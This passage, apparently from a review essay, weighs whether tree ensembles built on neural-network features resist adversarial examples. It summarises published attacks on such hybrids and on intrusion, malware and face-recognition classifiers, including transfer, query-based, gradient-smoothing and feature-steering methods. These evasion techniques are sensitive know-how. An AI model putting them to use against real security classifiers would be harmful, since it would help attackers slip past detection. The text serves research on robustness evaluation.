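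| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On the phishing data, ZOO hardly affected XGBoost, while Square Attack lowered its average accuracy below the 50% that guessing would achieve on two equally common classes. ZOO used more queries than Square Attack on this dataset, 980 per input at each budget against 150 by the study's formula. When Rajhans and Khawarey varied the share of features that ZOO examined from 12% to 100%, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970. In a test on fewer inputs, raising the number of steps from 20 to 200 left it at 0.920. On UNSW-NB15, examining more features lowered the index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above the result under Square Attack. The gap between the two attacks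 on XGBoost varied little over five random seeds, averaging 0.53 to 0.58 on each dataset.

Retraining also suggested that ZOO was measuring the wrong thing. Rajhans and Khawarey added examples from Square Attack to the phishing training data and retrained XGBoost. Its index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755. Its index under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928, which on its own would suggest that retraining had made the model slightly weaker.

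The random-forest results matter more here because Ding and colleagues' hybrids use forests. ZOO worked better on forests than on XGBoost on every dataset. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to averaging over trees, which makes the output smoother. Their forests also had deeper trees than their XGBoost models, which gave the output more and smaller steps. Ding and colleagues' trees were large too, with 1,000 nodes or more each in the main tests, so the XGBoost result may exaggerate how completely ZOO fails on their hybrids. But ZOO also overstated the robustness of forests, by much more on UNSW-NB15 (0.806 against 0.184) than on phishing data (0.915 against 0.793).

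Rajhans and Khawarey gave the attacks different query budgets and ran HopSkipJump on 120 inputs instead of 300. They let the attacker change every feature independently, which can produce impossible records, such as a byte count that doesn't fit the number of packets. A real attacker might therefore do worse. They also didn't run the black-box attacks on their neural network, so the table can't show whether trees are harder or easier to evade than a network.

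The tests also used no feature extractor, so they don't give a success rate for Square Attack on Ding and colleagues' hybrid. But they show that ZOO can fail almost completely on a tree ensemble that a short random search defeats, so ZOO's failure on the hybrid is much weaker evidence that the hybrid is hard to evade. Ding and colleagues could hardly have tried Square Attack, since the paper introducing it came out in 2020, a year after theirs.

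### The record of other defences

The hybrid is one of many defences that did well against the attacks its inventors chose. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading conference. The papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on spoiled gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and succeeded against the seventh, Defense-GAN, 45% of the time. The attacks didn't overturn the claims for the other two, adversarial training and a close variant of it.

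Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen newer defences from three leading conferences. The inventors had already tested nearly all of these with some adaptive attack, but the new attacks still substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, most of them to the level of an undefended model.

k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defenses, masked gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept. The model's score therefore stays roughly level between sudden jumps, much like a forest's. The paper that introduced it reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the score's slope over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image,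 and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

The closest relatives of the tree hybrid are systems that keep a neural network's features but replace its usual decision layer. One of these, deep k-nearest neighbours, compares an image's features at each layer with those of the training images and counts the labels of the 75 closest. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, tested it on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.2. It kept 88.9% accuracy under the adaptive attack designed by the method's inventors. The abrupt cut-off between neighbours and other images had hindered that attack, so Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the cut-off with a smooth curve in their own attack and followed the curve's gradient, which reduced accuracy to 17.4%.

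Another defence, based on error-correcting codes, trains several networks to produce the digits of a binary code and picks the class with the closest code. Its inventors reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second figure is too high to be the true accuracy under attack. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square, and with ten equally common classes no classifier can then get more than about 10% right. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to unstable arithmetic in the final steps. They removed those steps, and their attack reduced accuracy to below 5% at 0.031. Another defence assigns each image to the nearest of several fixed class centres. Standard attacks had reduced its accuracy to 24%, and an attack that moved the features directly towards a wrong centre reduced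 it to less than 0.5%.

The most instructive attack for judging the tree hybrid targeted a complicated generative classifier that worked on features from VGG, the network family Ding and colleagues also used. Tramèr and colleagues ignored the classifier and changed each image until its VGG features resembled those of an image from another class. This succeeded every time. The attack needs gradients only from the feature extractor, and a tree hybrid has a feature extractor too.

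Gaussian processes, which predict by similarity to known examples and estimate how uncertain each prediction is, have a more mixed record. *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* (Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) tested a CNN with a Gaussian process on top, the two trained together. On MNIST, 381 of 1,000 Carlini-Wagner attacks on this hybrid failed, and the successful ones needed larger changes than on a plain network. But this is another case where an attack with no fixed limit succeeded well under 100% of the time. In a separate test with FGSM, images made to fool the plain network caused the hybrid more errors than images computed from the hybrid's own gradient. Both results are on Athalye and colleagues' list of warning signs. Bradshaw and colleagues ran the transfer test because they suspected that the hybrid's gradient might point in unhelpful directions.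 On the transferred images, the hybrid still did better than the plain network and about as well as a deeper one.

Uncertainty estimates might expose an attack when the predicted class is wrong. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, found that simple limits on uncertainty rejected adversarial examples in many of their tests. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) then described an attack designed to produce low uncertainty as well as a wrong class. Gaussian-process classifiers misclassified the resulting examples with high confidence, and the paper concludes that uncertainty measures "cannot be used as a defense".

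### What the record says about one hybrid

A new decision layer can retain some of its benefit against better attacks. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) improved their attack and ran it on three nearest-neighbour hybrids. They measured the average ℓ2 distance to the adversarial examples it found, so a larger distance suggests more robustness. For comparison, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on two ordinary networks.

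| Classifier (MNIST) | Distance, older attack | Distance, newer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | – | 1.40 (Carlini-Wagner) |
| Neighbours at every layer | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Neighbours at one late layer | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Neighbours on compressed features | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Adversarially trained network | – | 2.83 (Carlini-Wagner) |

Under the older attack, all three hybrids looked much more robust than the plain network. Under the newer one, the advantage shrank to 26% for the hybrid that uses every layer and 9% for the one that uses a single layer, while the third hybrid did worse than the plain network. Both gains may be overstated. On a simpler problem where Sitawarin and Wagner could compute the exact minimum, their attack overshot it by 11%, so the attack's imprecision could account for the entire 9% gain, though it is less likely to explain all of the 26% gain. None of the hybrids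 was nearly as robust as the adversarially trained network.

Replacing the decision layer can therefore raise or lower a model's real robustness, and the record of broken defences doesn't prove that any particular tree hybrid is useless. Neither Athalye and colleagues nor Tramèr and colleagues tested a tree ensemble. Tramèr and colleagues kept all thirteen defences they had selected, whatever the outcome, but they chose each one to illustrate a different idea, so the thirteen aren't a random sample. They mainly criticised how the inventors had tested their defences, and they say that some of the techniques they defeated may have merit in another form.

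The case against the hybrid is strong on that narrower point, because defences tested more thoroughly than Ding and colleagues tested theirs have been broken. Athalye and colleagues point out that a critic needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none exists. Until someone tests the hybrid with attacks suited to trees, the low success rates of attacks against it shouldn't count as evidence of robustness.

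To support the stronger claim that the trees *only* hide the gradient, critics would have to find adversarial examples for the hybrid about as close to the original images as those for the plain network. They can't infer that such examples exist from the missing gradient, because some models without a gradient are robust. In the study of intrusion detectors described earlier, an exact search confirmed that a random forest and XGBoost withstood all the permitted changes. But Rajhans and Khawarey found the same two kinds of model easy to fool on other network traffic, with different limits on the attacker.

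## The case that it helps against attackers who cannot see the trees

People who hold a third view agree with most of what the critics say. An attacker who has the whole hybrid may well find adversarial examples for it, but many attackers don't have it. A company that runs a malware filter or a face-recognition gate usually keeps its model private, so an attacker has to rely on transfer attacks. If adding a forest makes those attacks fail more often, it is worth doing even though a better-informed attacker could defeat the hybrid.

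Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, describe how much such an attacker has to guess. When they tried to test large technology companies' models through public interfaces, they didn't know what data the companies had used, how many examples of each class it contained, or which kind of model the companies had trained. To measure the effect, they collected separate sets of pictures from Google and Bing for three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and ran about 13,000 tests. Attacks were noticeably weaker when the surrogate, the model used to craft them, differed from the victim in its data, class balance or architecture. A forest on top of a network would be one more difference that the attacker might not expect.

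Some attackers also need to be almost certain of success. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, give the example of someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success is too low. They conclude that transfer attacks are a much smaller threat than most researchers believe. That may be right for spies and fugitives, but a 1% success rate is enough for a spammer who sends a million messages.

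### Why attacks transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much damage a transferred attack does. Let ℓ be the target's loss on an input, which is high when the target is wrong, and let ℓ̂ be the surrogate's loss on the same input. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the attacker's best small step on the surrogate has length ε and follows the surrogate's gradient, ∇ℓ̂. If the target's loss changes roughly in a straight line over that distance, the step raises it by

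Δℓ = ε · (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / ‖∇ℓ̂‖ ≤ ε‖∇ℓ‖.

The right-hand side is the increase a white-box attacker would achieve by following the target's gradient. The transferred attack achieves that increase multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. It is therefore most effective when the target's gradient is large and the surrogate's gradient points in the same direction.

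Whether an attack transfers also depends on how stable the surrogate is. Demontis and colleagues measured how much a surrogate's loss at a given point varied when they retrained it on different samples of the same kind of data. If the loss varies a lot, the attack has probably exploited a quirk of that particular surrogate. In their tests, attacks made with simple, strongly regularised surrogates, which have smoother losses, transferred better on average than attacks made with complex ones. This held even when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data.

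A transferred attack can raise a forest's loss even though the forest's gradient is zero almost everywhere. The formula predicts no increase because it approximates the loss with a straight line, which is a poor approximation when the forest's output changes in jumps. In the earlier example with three trees, the picture has features z = (0.62, 0.30) and gets two votes to one for "cat". Suppose the attacker can't see the trees and uses the linear score 2z₁ + z₂ as a surrogate. To lower that score as much as possible with a budget of 0.03, the attacker reduces z₁ by 0.027 and z₂ by 0.013. The new z₁ is 0.593, below the threshold of 0.6, so the forest now classifies the picture as "dog" by two votes to one.

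The useful measure for a forest is therefore how many thresholds an attacker can cross within the budget by following the surrogate's gradient. A forest resists transfer if those thresholds are far away or if the surrogate pushes the features in directions that change few votes, but having no gradient doesn't ensure either.

### How often transferred attacks fool trees

Demontis and colleagues attacked forests of 30 trees that told handwritten 8s from 9s. The attacker trained surrogates on a separate set of digits and never queried the forest. Attacks computed on most of the other models fooled the forests even when they could change the image only slightly. One tree had a split that treated the image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack changed the answer by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028, about seven of the 255 grey levels.

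A tree's training algorithm picks its thresholds from values in the data, so if a pixel is black in nearly every image of one digit, the threshold for that pixel may end up very close to black. An ℓ2 attack changes almost every pixel slightly, so it is likely to flip at least one split on every path through a tree.

Forests did much better when Demontis and colleagues used them to detect Android malware. The detector described each app with 5,000 yes-or-no features, and the attacker could add at most 30 and remove none. Changing so few features rarely affected all the trees. A hybrid that classifies images is probably more like the digit classifier, because changing the pixels can shift most of the network's features at once. Many of those features, like the black pixels, are also exactly zero for some classes, so the trees may learn similarly fragile thresholds.

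Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that a decision tree was the easiest target. They trained several kinds of model on MNIST's ten digits, made adversarial examples on each, and tried them on the others. A single decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, depending on which model they were made on, while a neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. The attacks were strong, with FGSM changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. However, examples made on the tree were changed much less than the rest (an average of about 1%, compared with 11.5%), which may account for some of the lowest rates.

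Averaging many trees removes much of the instability of a single tree, so a single tree is a poor guide to how a forest behaves. In a better test, Katzir and Elovici made 100,000 adversarial examples on one MNIST network, using a method that leaves each example very close to that network's decision boundary. They then tried the examples on 100 other networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and on 100 random forests. On average, an example fooled 8% of the networks and 74% of the forests.

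They nevertheless consider the forests harder for an attacker to predict, because the success rate varied more between examples, with a standard deviation of 0.37 compared with 0.18 for the networks. But this variation could help an attacker. With an average success rate of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.37, about 71% of the variance in whether an attack succeeds comes from the choice of example and only 29% from the choice of forest. Examples that fool one forest therefore tend to fool most others. An attacker who knew the target was a forest and had similar data could train a few forests and keep only the examples that fooled them all.

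Studies of security data report a wide range of transfer rates to forests. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports the highest, finding that 94% of examples made on a logistic regression model also fooled a random forest that detects credit-card fraud. In malware detection, *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) found that FGSM examples made on a neural network fooled a random forest 18.9% of the time at a budget of 0.01 and 38.9% at 0.075. The rates for PGD were lower, at 16.0% and 32.5%. The study attributes this to PGD fitting its examples too closely to the neural network's decision boundary. A low success rate for a transferred PGD attack may therefore reflect the choice of attack as much as the strength of the forest.

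The broadest comparison comes from Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*. Alatawi ran eight attacks on a neural network that detects network intrusions and tried the results on fourteen other detectors. The published recall figures, meaning the share of malicious records caught, mix 230,879 unaltered records with 205,224 altered ones, and so understate the damage. The last column below separates them. (The same calculation for the average of all fifteen models gives an attack success rate of 56%, which matches the average Alatawi reports.)

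| Detector | Recall, unaltered records | Recall, mixed records | Estimated recall, altered records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 80% | 68% |
| Standard gradient boosting | 94% | 76% | 56% |
| XGBoost | 97% | 74% | 48% |
| Random forest | 97% | 65% | 29% |
| The surrogate itself | 92% | 57% | 18% |

The random forest caught fewer than a third of the altered records, and a small neural network caught about two thirds. LightGBM caught the most, but its balanced accuracy implies that it also flagged about 6% of normal traffic before any attack, compared with about 1% for the forest and the small network. A detector that flags more traffic will also catch more disguised attacks, so part of LightGBM's lead may come from a lower threshold for flagging traffic. Alatawi altered the recorded measurements directly, without checking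 that real network traffic could produce the altered values, so these attacks may be harder to carry out in practice.

Results for deep forests, which stack layers of forests so that each layer works on the outputs of the one before, are mixed. Ali, Mohammed and Ahmad (2024), in *Vulnerability of Deep Forest to Adversarial Attacks*, found that adversarial examples made for other kinds of model also fooled deep forests, although training on altered inputs helped. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning deep forest for face anti-spoofing*, used a deep forest to tell real faces from photographs or replayed videos. Adversarial examples raised its equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, by less than three percentage points. The deep forest was more robust than a CNN and a vision transformer, another type of image network,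 but Cai, Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this robustness to a preprocessing step that replaces colours with local texture patterns.

### Where the network is cut

None of those forests sat on a neural network's features, and for hybrids the choice of features makes an enormous difference. Ding and colleagues had found that examples made on the original network rarely fooled their hybrids. They also tested what happens when the forest starts at a later layer:

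| Network | Where the forest starts | Hybrid's accuracy | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 7th activation layer | 83.3% | 36.9% |
| AlexNet | 6th activation layer | 82.7% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16 | 14th activation layer | 93.6% | 57.3% |
| VGG-16 | 8th activation layer | 90.6% | 9.7% |
| VGG-16 | 7th activation layer | 84.4% | 5.6% |

In AlexNet, moving the cut by a single activation layer multiplied the transfer rate by almost eight.

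To choose the cut, Ding and colleagues measured how far the Carlini-Wagner attack had moved the features at each layer k, relative to their size:

Dₖ = average of ‖ãₖ − aₖ‖ / ‖aₖ‖,

where aₖ is the layer's output for the original image and ãₖ its output for the altered one. In AlexNet the figure was 0.01 at the first activation layer and 0.17 at the fifth. It then jumped to 0.43 at the sixth and reached 0.62 at the eighth. The attack makes a tiny change to the image, and the network amplifies it on the way to the decision. A forest that starts before most of the amplification gets features that have hardly moved.

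An attack on the network carries over to a forest built on its late features because the network's original decision layer computes its scores from those features. The attack can change the scores only by moving the features into the region that the network assigns to the wrong class. A forest trained on the same features and labels will have roughly the same boundaries, so the altered image lands on the wrong side of both. In the terms of Demontis and colleagues, the surrogate (the network) is almost perfectly aligned with the target (the forest).

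The effect of forest size supports this explanation. On VGG-16's late features, replacing ten small trees with 300 large ones raised accuracy from 93.4% to 93.6% and the success rate of transferred attacks from 48.6% to 57.3%. The larger forest reproduced the network's predictions more closely, including its mistakes. Larger forests were harder to fool only when they used features from earlier layers.

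An early cut also reduces accuracy on ordinary images, by an amount that depends heavily on the network. Moving the cut in VGG-16 from the 14th activation layer to the 7th lowered the transfer rate by 52 points but also lowered accuracy by nine points, while AlexNet lost only 0.6 points of accuracy. The best result also depends on exactly where the forest starts. Within the same block of AlexNet, starting the forest after the activation step gave a transfer rate of 4.8%, while starting it just before that step, or after the pooling or rescaling that follows, gave 10.6% to 10.9%. Ding and colleagues reported the best of these positions as their main result, so a typical hybrid of this kind might have about twice the transfer rate they reported.

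The early cut also works against the Carlini-Wagner attack specifically, because that attack targeted the network's final scores and was not designed to move the middle features any further than that required. An attacker who knows where the cut is can target those features instead.

### Would another network do as well?

The middle view holds only if the trees add something that a simpler change wouldn't. Ding and colleagues compare their hybrids' transfer rates with the attack's 100% success rate on the original network. But the attacker computed the examples on that network, so almost any other model would have misclassified fewer of them. The right comparison is with a second neural network trained separately for the same task.

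Katzir and Elovici found that between MNIST networks that differed only in their starting weights, 2% of adversarial examples transferred in the targeted sense, meaning that the second network made the same mistake as the first. For VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, the rate was 23%. For Ding and colleagues' hybrids, the targeted rates were 4.4% on MNIST and 9.7% for VGG-16. On this rough comparison, the forest gave no advantage on MNIST and a moderate one on CIFAR-10. The two teams used different attacks and networks, so neither gap is reliable, but the benefit of the trees is clearly much smaller than a fall from 100%.

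Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of Random Deep Feature Selection for Securing Image Manipulation Detectors*, ran a more careful version of this test, with no trees. Their networks detect whether someone has edited a photograph, for example by resizing it or smoothing it with a median filter. They kept each network's feature extractor and trained a new decision layer on a random subset of the features, chosen with a secret key. The new layer was either a retrained copy of the network's last layers or a support vector machine. The attacker knew the original network completely and was unaware of the defence. For one of the two networks, which has 1,728 features, accuracy was as follows:

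| New decision layer | Resizing, no attack | Resizing, iterative FGSM | Resizing, L-BFGS | Median filter, no attack | Median filter, iterative FGSM | Median filter, L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained layers, all features | 98.0% | 0.6% | 20.3% | 99.0% | 4.3% | 39.7% |
| Retrained layers, 30 features | 97.0% | 43.4% | 48.8% | 96.8% | 30.8% | 56.1% |
| Support vector machine, all features | 95.1% | 31.0% | 39.4% | 98.0% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
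| Support vector machine, 30 features | 92.8% | 70.1% | 69.6% | 94.5% | 19.1% | 50.7% |

(L-BFGS is an early attack that, like Carlini-Wagner, looks for the smallest change that causes an error.)

Choosing 30 features at random helped in every one of these comparisons. With all the features, changing the type of decision layer didn't reliably reduce transfer. The support vector machine resisted transfer better than the retrained layers on resizing but worse on median filtering. Barni and colleagues say that the change of architecture reduces the attack's success further, but their median-filter results contradict this.

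A random forest also picks features at random, but separately at each split, so several hundred trees together can use nearly all the features. The forest therefore gets less of the protection that comes from ignoring most of them. A hybrid whose trees could use only a small, secret subset might do better, although the attacker could still make every feature misleading.

Some gains in this study are also smaller than they appear. Barni and colleagues attacked only edited images, so a detector that labels more images as edited will look more robust. In another of their tasks, a detector with only five features scored 73.0% on ordinary images and 89.2% on attacked ones. In several cases, the retrained layers withstood the attack without any feature selection. For the other network, for example, accuracy on resized images was still 89.8% after PGD when the detector used all the features.

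Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues applied the same idea to network traffic in *Resisting Deep Learning Models Against Adversarial Attack Transferability via Feature Randomization* (2022). They fed random CNN features to a support vector machine and report that this reduced attack transfer by more than 60% against attackers with limited knowledge of the target.

### Why measured transfer rates are often too low

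An attack that minimizes the change to an input is badly suited to transfer, because its examples only just cross the surrogate's boundary. An attacker with a fixed budget does better to use all of it to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer. For this reason, Demontis and colleagues used maximum-confidence attacks throughout.

Research on detecting edited photographs shows how much this choice can affect a conclusion. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* (2018) found that adversarial examples generally didn't transfer between networks that detect edits, and suggested that defenders could exploit this. Two years later, *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) continued the attack until the wrong class beat the others by a set margin. The resulting images transferred better,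 with only slightly more distortion.

Ding and colleagues used no such margin in their borrowed-gradient test and counted only targeted successes. In Katzir and Elovici's experiments, untargeted transfer between networks was more common than targeted transfer, at 8% against 2% on MNIST and 36% against 23% on CIFAR-10.

Ding and colleagues also averaged over the nine target classes, which can understate the risk from an attacker who accepts any wrong answer and can try all nine. An average success rate of 4.8% could mean that this attacker succeeds on only 4.8% of images, if the same images fail for every target, or on as many as 43%, if each vulnerable image fails for just one target. For VGG-16's average of 9.7%, the upper limit is 87%. The published averages don't show where in these ranges the true rates fall.

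### Attackers who can ask questions

An attacker who can't see the trees may still be able to query the model. Papernot and colleagues attacked image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing what kind of models they were. They sent 800 queries to each, trained a logistic regression surrogate on the answers, and used it to make adversarial examples. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%.

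An attacker who can query the hybrid can train a surrogate on its decisions, which removes much of the mismatch that the middle view relies on. When Ding and colleagues ran this kind of attack on their hybrids, the forest made almost no difference to the success rate. If the model also returns confidence scores, the attacker can skip the surrogate and search at random for inputs that fool the model. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, a random forest trained on examples from such a search still had only 7% accuracy at the largest budget.

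The middle view is therefore most plausible for a narrow group of attackers who can't query the model, don't know which layer feeds the forest, and have only the original network or a similar one to work with. An operator can keep more attackers in that group by hiding scores and limiting queries, but those measures would also protect a plain neural network.

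## What happens when the attacker knows about the trees

An attacker with a complete copy of the hybrid can take the trees into account, which the best-informed attacker in Ding and colleagues' tests did not do. The trees still give no useful gradient, so the attacker needs either a substitute for the gradient or a goal that doesn't involve the trees.

### Ways around the missing gradient

A gradient attack alternates between two passes. The forward pass computes the model's answer for the current image, and the backward pass works back through the layers to find how each pixel affects that answer. Athalye and colleagues devised a method for models that contain a step with no useful derivative, which they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Applied to a hybrid, it runs the real forest in the forward pass. In the backward pass, where the forest would return only zeros,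 the attacker substitutes a smooth function g that behaves much like the forest:

∂s/∂x ≈ ∂g/∂z · ∂z/∂x.

The second factor comes from the feature extractor and is exact. The first is slightly wrong, so each step goes in a slightly wrong direction and the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps in their attacks. They also tried using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, which was many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another. That approach attacks the substitute, so nothing corrects the attack where the substitute differs from the real model.

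The attacker can train a small network to serve as g or derive g from the trees themselves. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, took the second route (this is a different Ding). They replaced each yes-or-no split with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(zⱼ − v) / (τσⱼ))).

Here zⱼ is the feature the split uses, v is its threshold, σⱼ is the feature's standard deviation in the training data, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The input now goes down both branches, with weight q on the "above" side and 1 − q on the "below" side. A leaf's weight is the product of the weights along its path, and the tree's output is the weighted sum of its leaves.

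The three-tree example from earlier shows what the temperature does. The picture has features z = (0.62, 0.30), and two of the three trees vote "cat". With σⱼ set to 1 for simplicity, the smoothed forest gives:

| Temperature τ | Smoothed share of "cat" votes | Slope for z₁ | Slope for z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.667 | 0.0000007 | practically 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.545 | 2.11 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

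With smoothing at 0.001, the smoothed forest matches the real one, but its slope is too small to follow. At 0.05, the slope points toward a lower z₁, mainly because z₁ is just above the threshold of 0.6. At 1, there is still a slope, but the smoothed forest no longer represents the thresholds accurately. For a picture with z = (0.70, 0.05), the real trees vote two to one for "cat", but the smoothed share for "cat" is 0.496, so the smoothed forest predicts "dog". An attacker who trusted it would wrongly think this picture already fooled the model.

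Castiglione and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice. A temperature of 0.1 usually worked better than 0.001, but a temperature of 1 did poorly on credit data because the real forest correctly classified examples that the smoothed forest got wrong. On a breast-cancer dataset, their attack cut a forest's accuracy from 95.4% to 7.4% when it could move each feature by up to 20 percentile points. Random changes within the same limits lowered it only to 89.9%. These forests had no neural network underneath and were small, with 100 trees, each at most four splits deep. Computing every path in forests as large as Ding and colleagues' would take far more computation. Castiglione and colleagues also tested a shortcut that follows one randomly chosen path per tree, and it worked nearly as well.

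An attacker can also avoid the forest's gradient altogether by steering the features. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, chose a guide image from another class and looked for a small change to the original that gave it the guide's features:

minimise ‖F(x′) − F(x_g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ,

where x_g is the guide. If the features match exactly, any decision layer must treat the two images alike, whether it consists of trees or not. With a limit of 10 out of 255 colour levels, the networks that Sabour and colleagues attacked gave the altered image the guide's class in 95% to 100% of cases.

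Steering does more than an attacker needs, however, because a forest changes its answer once enough trees change their votes, even if most of the features still resemble the original's. The adaptive attack in the original deep k-nearest neighbours paper steered the first layer's features towards a guide. Sitawarin and Wagner called this goal excessively strict, since the attacker needs only a large share of the neighbours to come from the wrong class. In one of their comparisons, accuracy was 50.0% under steering and 0.6% under their smoothed attack, with almost the same average change to the images. Steering is also harder near the input, where Sabour and colleagues had to allow larger changes. A failed steering attack on a hybrid whose forest uses features from early layers would therefore be weak evidence that the hybrid is robust.

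### Augmented Random Forest

The most informative adaptive test of a forest on top of a neural network is in *Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest*, a 2021 preprint by Gilad Cohen and Raja Giryes, revised in 2024. Their system, Augmented Random Forest, makes 256 random variants of each image by rotating, shifting, zooming, flipping, recolouring and blurring it, and by adding noise. A ResNet-34 gives each variant one score per class, which makes 2,560 scores per image for CIFAR-10's ten classes. A forest of 1,000 trees uses these scores to choose the class.

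Cohen and Giryes trained the forest on scores from clean images and from images altered by ten ordinary attacks. They used 7,500 images from the official test set for training and the other 2,500 to measure accuracy. The forest uses the network's final scores, while Ding and colleagues' best hybrids use features from the middle layers. Replacing the scores with features from the layer just before them barely changed the results under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

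They ran three kinds of attack at a budget of 0.031:

- Ordinary PGD attacks the bare ResNet for 100 steps. The attacker is unaware of both the variants and the forest.
- Averaged PGD takes ten steps, each based on the average over 256 fresh variants. The attacker knows the network and how the system draws the variants, but nothing about the forest.
- For the imitation attack, Cohen and Giryes trained a six-layer network to reproduce the forest's outputs, attached it to the ResNet and attacked the combination for ten steps. They then tried the resulting images on the real forest.

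| System (CIFAR-10) | No attack | Ordinary PGD | Averaged PGD | Imitation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 alone | 94.9% | 0.0% | – | – |
| With variants, scores added up | 91.7% | 72.8% | 5.1% | 8.4% |
| With variants and forest | 93.8% | 77.9% | 5.5% | 8.8% |

Nearly all the apparent protection comes from the random variants. They raise accuracy under ordinary PGD from zero to 72.8%, and the forest adds another five percentage points. When the attacker accounts for the variants, accuracy collapses with or without the forest. Every score Cohen and Giryes report in the last column is a multiple of 0.4%, which suggests they used 250 images. If so, the classifier got 22 images right with the forest and 21 without it.

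The forest kept a small advantage on all four datasets in the study. The other three are CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes).

| Data | Averaged PGD, no forest | Averaged PGD, forest | Imitation attack, no forest | Imitation attack, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.1% | 5.5% | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.2% | 11.1% | 12.0% | 12.8% |
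| SVHN | 19.9% | 21.0% | 32.8% | 34.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 6.7% | 9.2% | 11.6% | 15.2% |

Under averaged PGD on Tiny ImageNet, the gain was about 60 more correct answers out of 2,500, which is probably too large to be due to chance. But it is small compared with the accuracy lost to the attack, and a stronger attack might remove it.

A stronger attack almost certainly exists. Accuracy was higher under the imitation attack than under averaged PGD on every dataset, although the imitation attacker knew more. Cohen and Giryes describe the imitation attack as BPDA, but they generated the images using only the ResNet and the imitation, and used the real forest only to score them. Athalye and colleagues had already found this version to be much weaker. The attack also ran for only ten steps, because 256 variants per step made it slow. The figures for the forest are therefore upper limits on its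 accuracy under attack. That hardly matters for the undefended ResNet, since even these weak attacks defeated the system.

### What the forest contributed

The five points that the forest added under ordinary PGD might seem to come from its missing gradient. Cohen and Giryes's supplementary material points to a different cause. They trained other classifiers on the same scores and ran the same non-adaptive attacks:

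| Decision layer (CIFAR-10) | No attack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner (ℓ2) | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the variants | 91.8% | 73.3% | 82.3% | 88.4% |
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 72.3% | 81.2% | 89.6% |
| Linear support vector machine | 89.4% | 65.2% | 76.9% | 87.6% |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | 93.5% | 78.2% | 84.8% | 91.6% |
| Random forest | 93.8% | 77.9% | 84.4% | 91.2% |

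The curved support vector machine does as well as the forest, and the two never differ by more than 0.8 points across the study's ten attacks. This support vector machine has a smooth gradient, so the forest's lack of one can't explain the gain. None of the attacks used the decision layer's gradient in any case, because Cohen and Giryes computed them on the ResNet alone. Both successful classifiers can draw curved or irregular boundaries between patterns of scores, which the linear classifiers can't do. The forest still reached 78.2% accuracy under PGD when Cohen and Giryes left that attack out of its training, so it had not simply memorised the attacks it trained on.

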